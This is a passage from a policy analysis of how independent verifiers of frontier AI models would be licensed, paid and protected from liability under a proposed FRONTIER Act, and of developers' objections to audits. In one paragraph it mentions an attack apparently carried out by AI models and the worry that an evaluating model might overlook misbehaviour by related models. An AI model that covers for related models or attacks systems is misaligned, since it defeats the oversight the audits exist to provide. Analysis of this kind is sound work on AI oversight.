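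The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a reason to resist this pressure. A verifier with three equal-sized clients would lose a third of its income if one left, but all of its licensed work if the government revoked its licence. The government could revoke the licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate solution. Fixed terms would protect verifiers more directly, because a developer would have to keep a critical verifier until the term ended.

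**Payment.** Every American rule that mentions fees lets the developer pay them. METR refuses fees but used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The credits paid for a model from the same family as the attackers, and investigators might reasonably worry that it would overlook misbehaviour by related models. A rule on payment should therefore cover free computing as well as cash. Alternatively, a public fund could buy the computing from another company.

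**Liability.** Verifiers might refuse the work if victims of an AI disaster could sue them for failing to foresee it. The FRONTIER Act would protect them from nearly all such claims, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This seems too generous, because victims could not sue even a grossly careless verifier. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice. The bill's immunity covers claims that arise from catastrophic risks, so a developer could probably still sue a verifier that leaked its trade secrets.

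### The developers' objections

Developers worry most about leaks, which Charnock and colleagues consider unlikely. A leak could still be very damaging, and the developer would bear the harm while much of the benefit of testing goes to the public. This is a good reason to penalize leaks by law, but a weak reason to refuse access altogether, since companies already share secrets with financial auditors and possible buyers.

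Audits also take up staff time and can delay a release, as Charnock and colleagues concede. They add that a model may change so much during 20 business days that the evaluators end up testing the wrong version. They suggest standard procedures and one staff member to deal with the evaluators. A short second test of the final version would also help, since the evaluators would already have their tools ready.

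Trump postponed signing an earlier version of his executive order because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead. A month is a long delay if a rival releases its model in the meantime. This is a reason not to test only some companies, and the FRONTIER Act would partly address it by applying the same rules to every developer above a certain size. The Act would not address the concern about Chinese competitors that do not operate in the United States.

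The software industry has opposed even a register of auditors. In August 2025 its main trade group, BSA, asked California's senators to reject AB 1405, which then still contained the 12-month ban on changing sides (BSA, 2025).

A better objection is that nobody yet knows how to do some of this work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about OpenAI's own blueprint for federal rules, which relies on evaluation and auditing methods "that do not yet exist". If Congress required audits before good methods were available, auditors might certify companies based on paperwork. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and would begin with AAL-1, which auditors can already carry out. The FRONTIER Act also includes a delay, so very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government had licensed the first one able to do the work.
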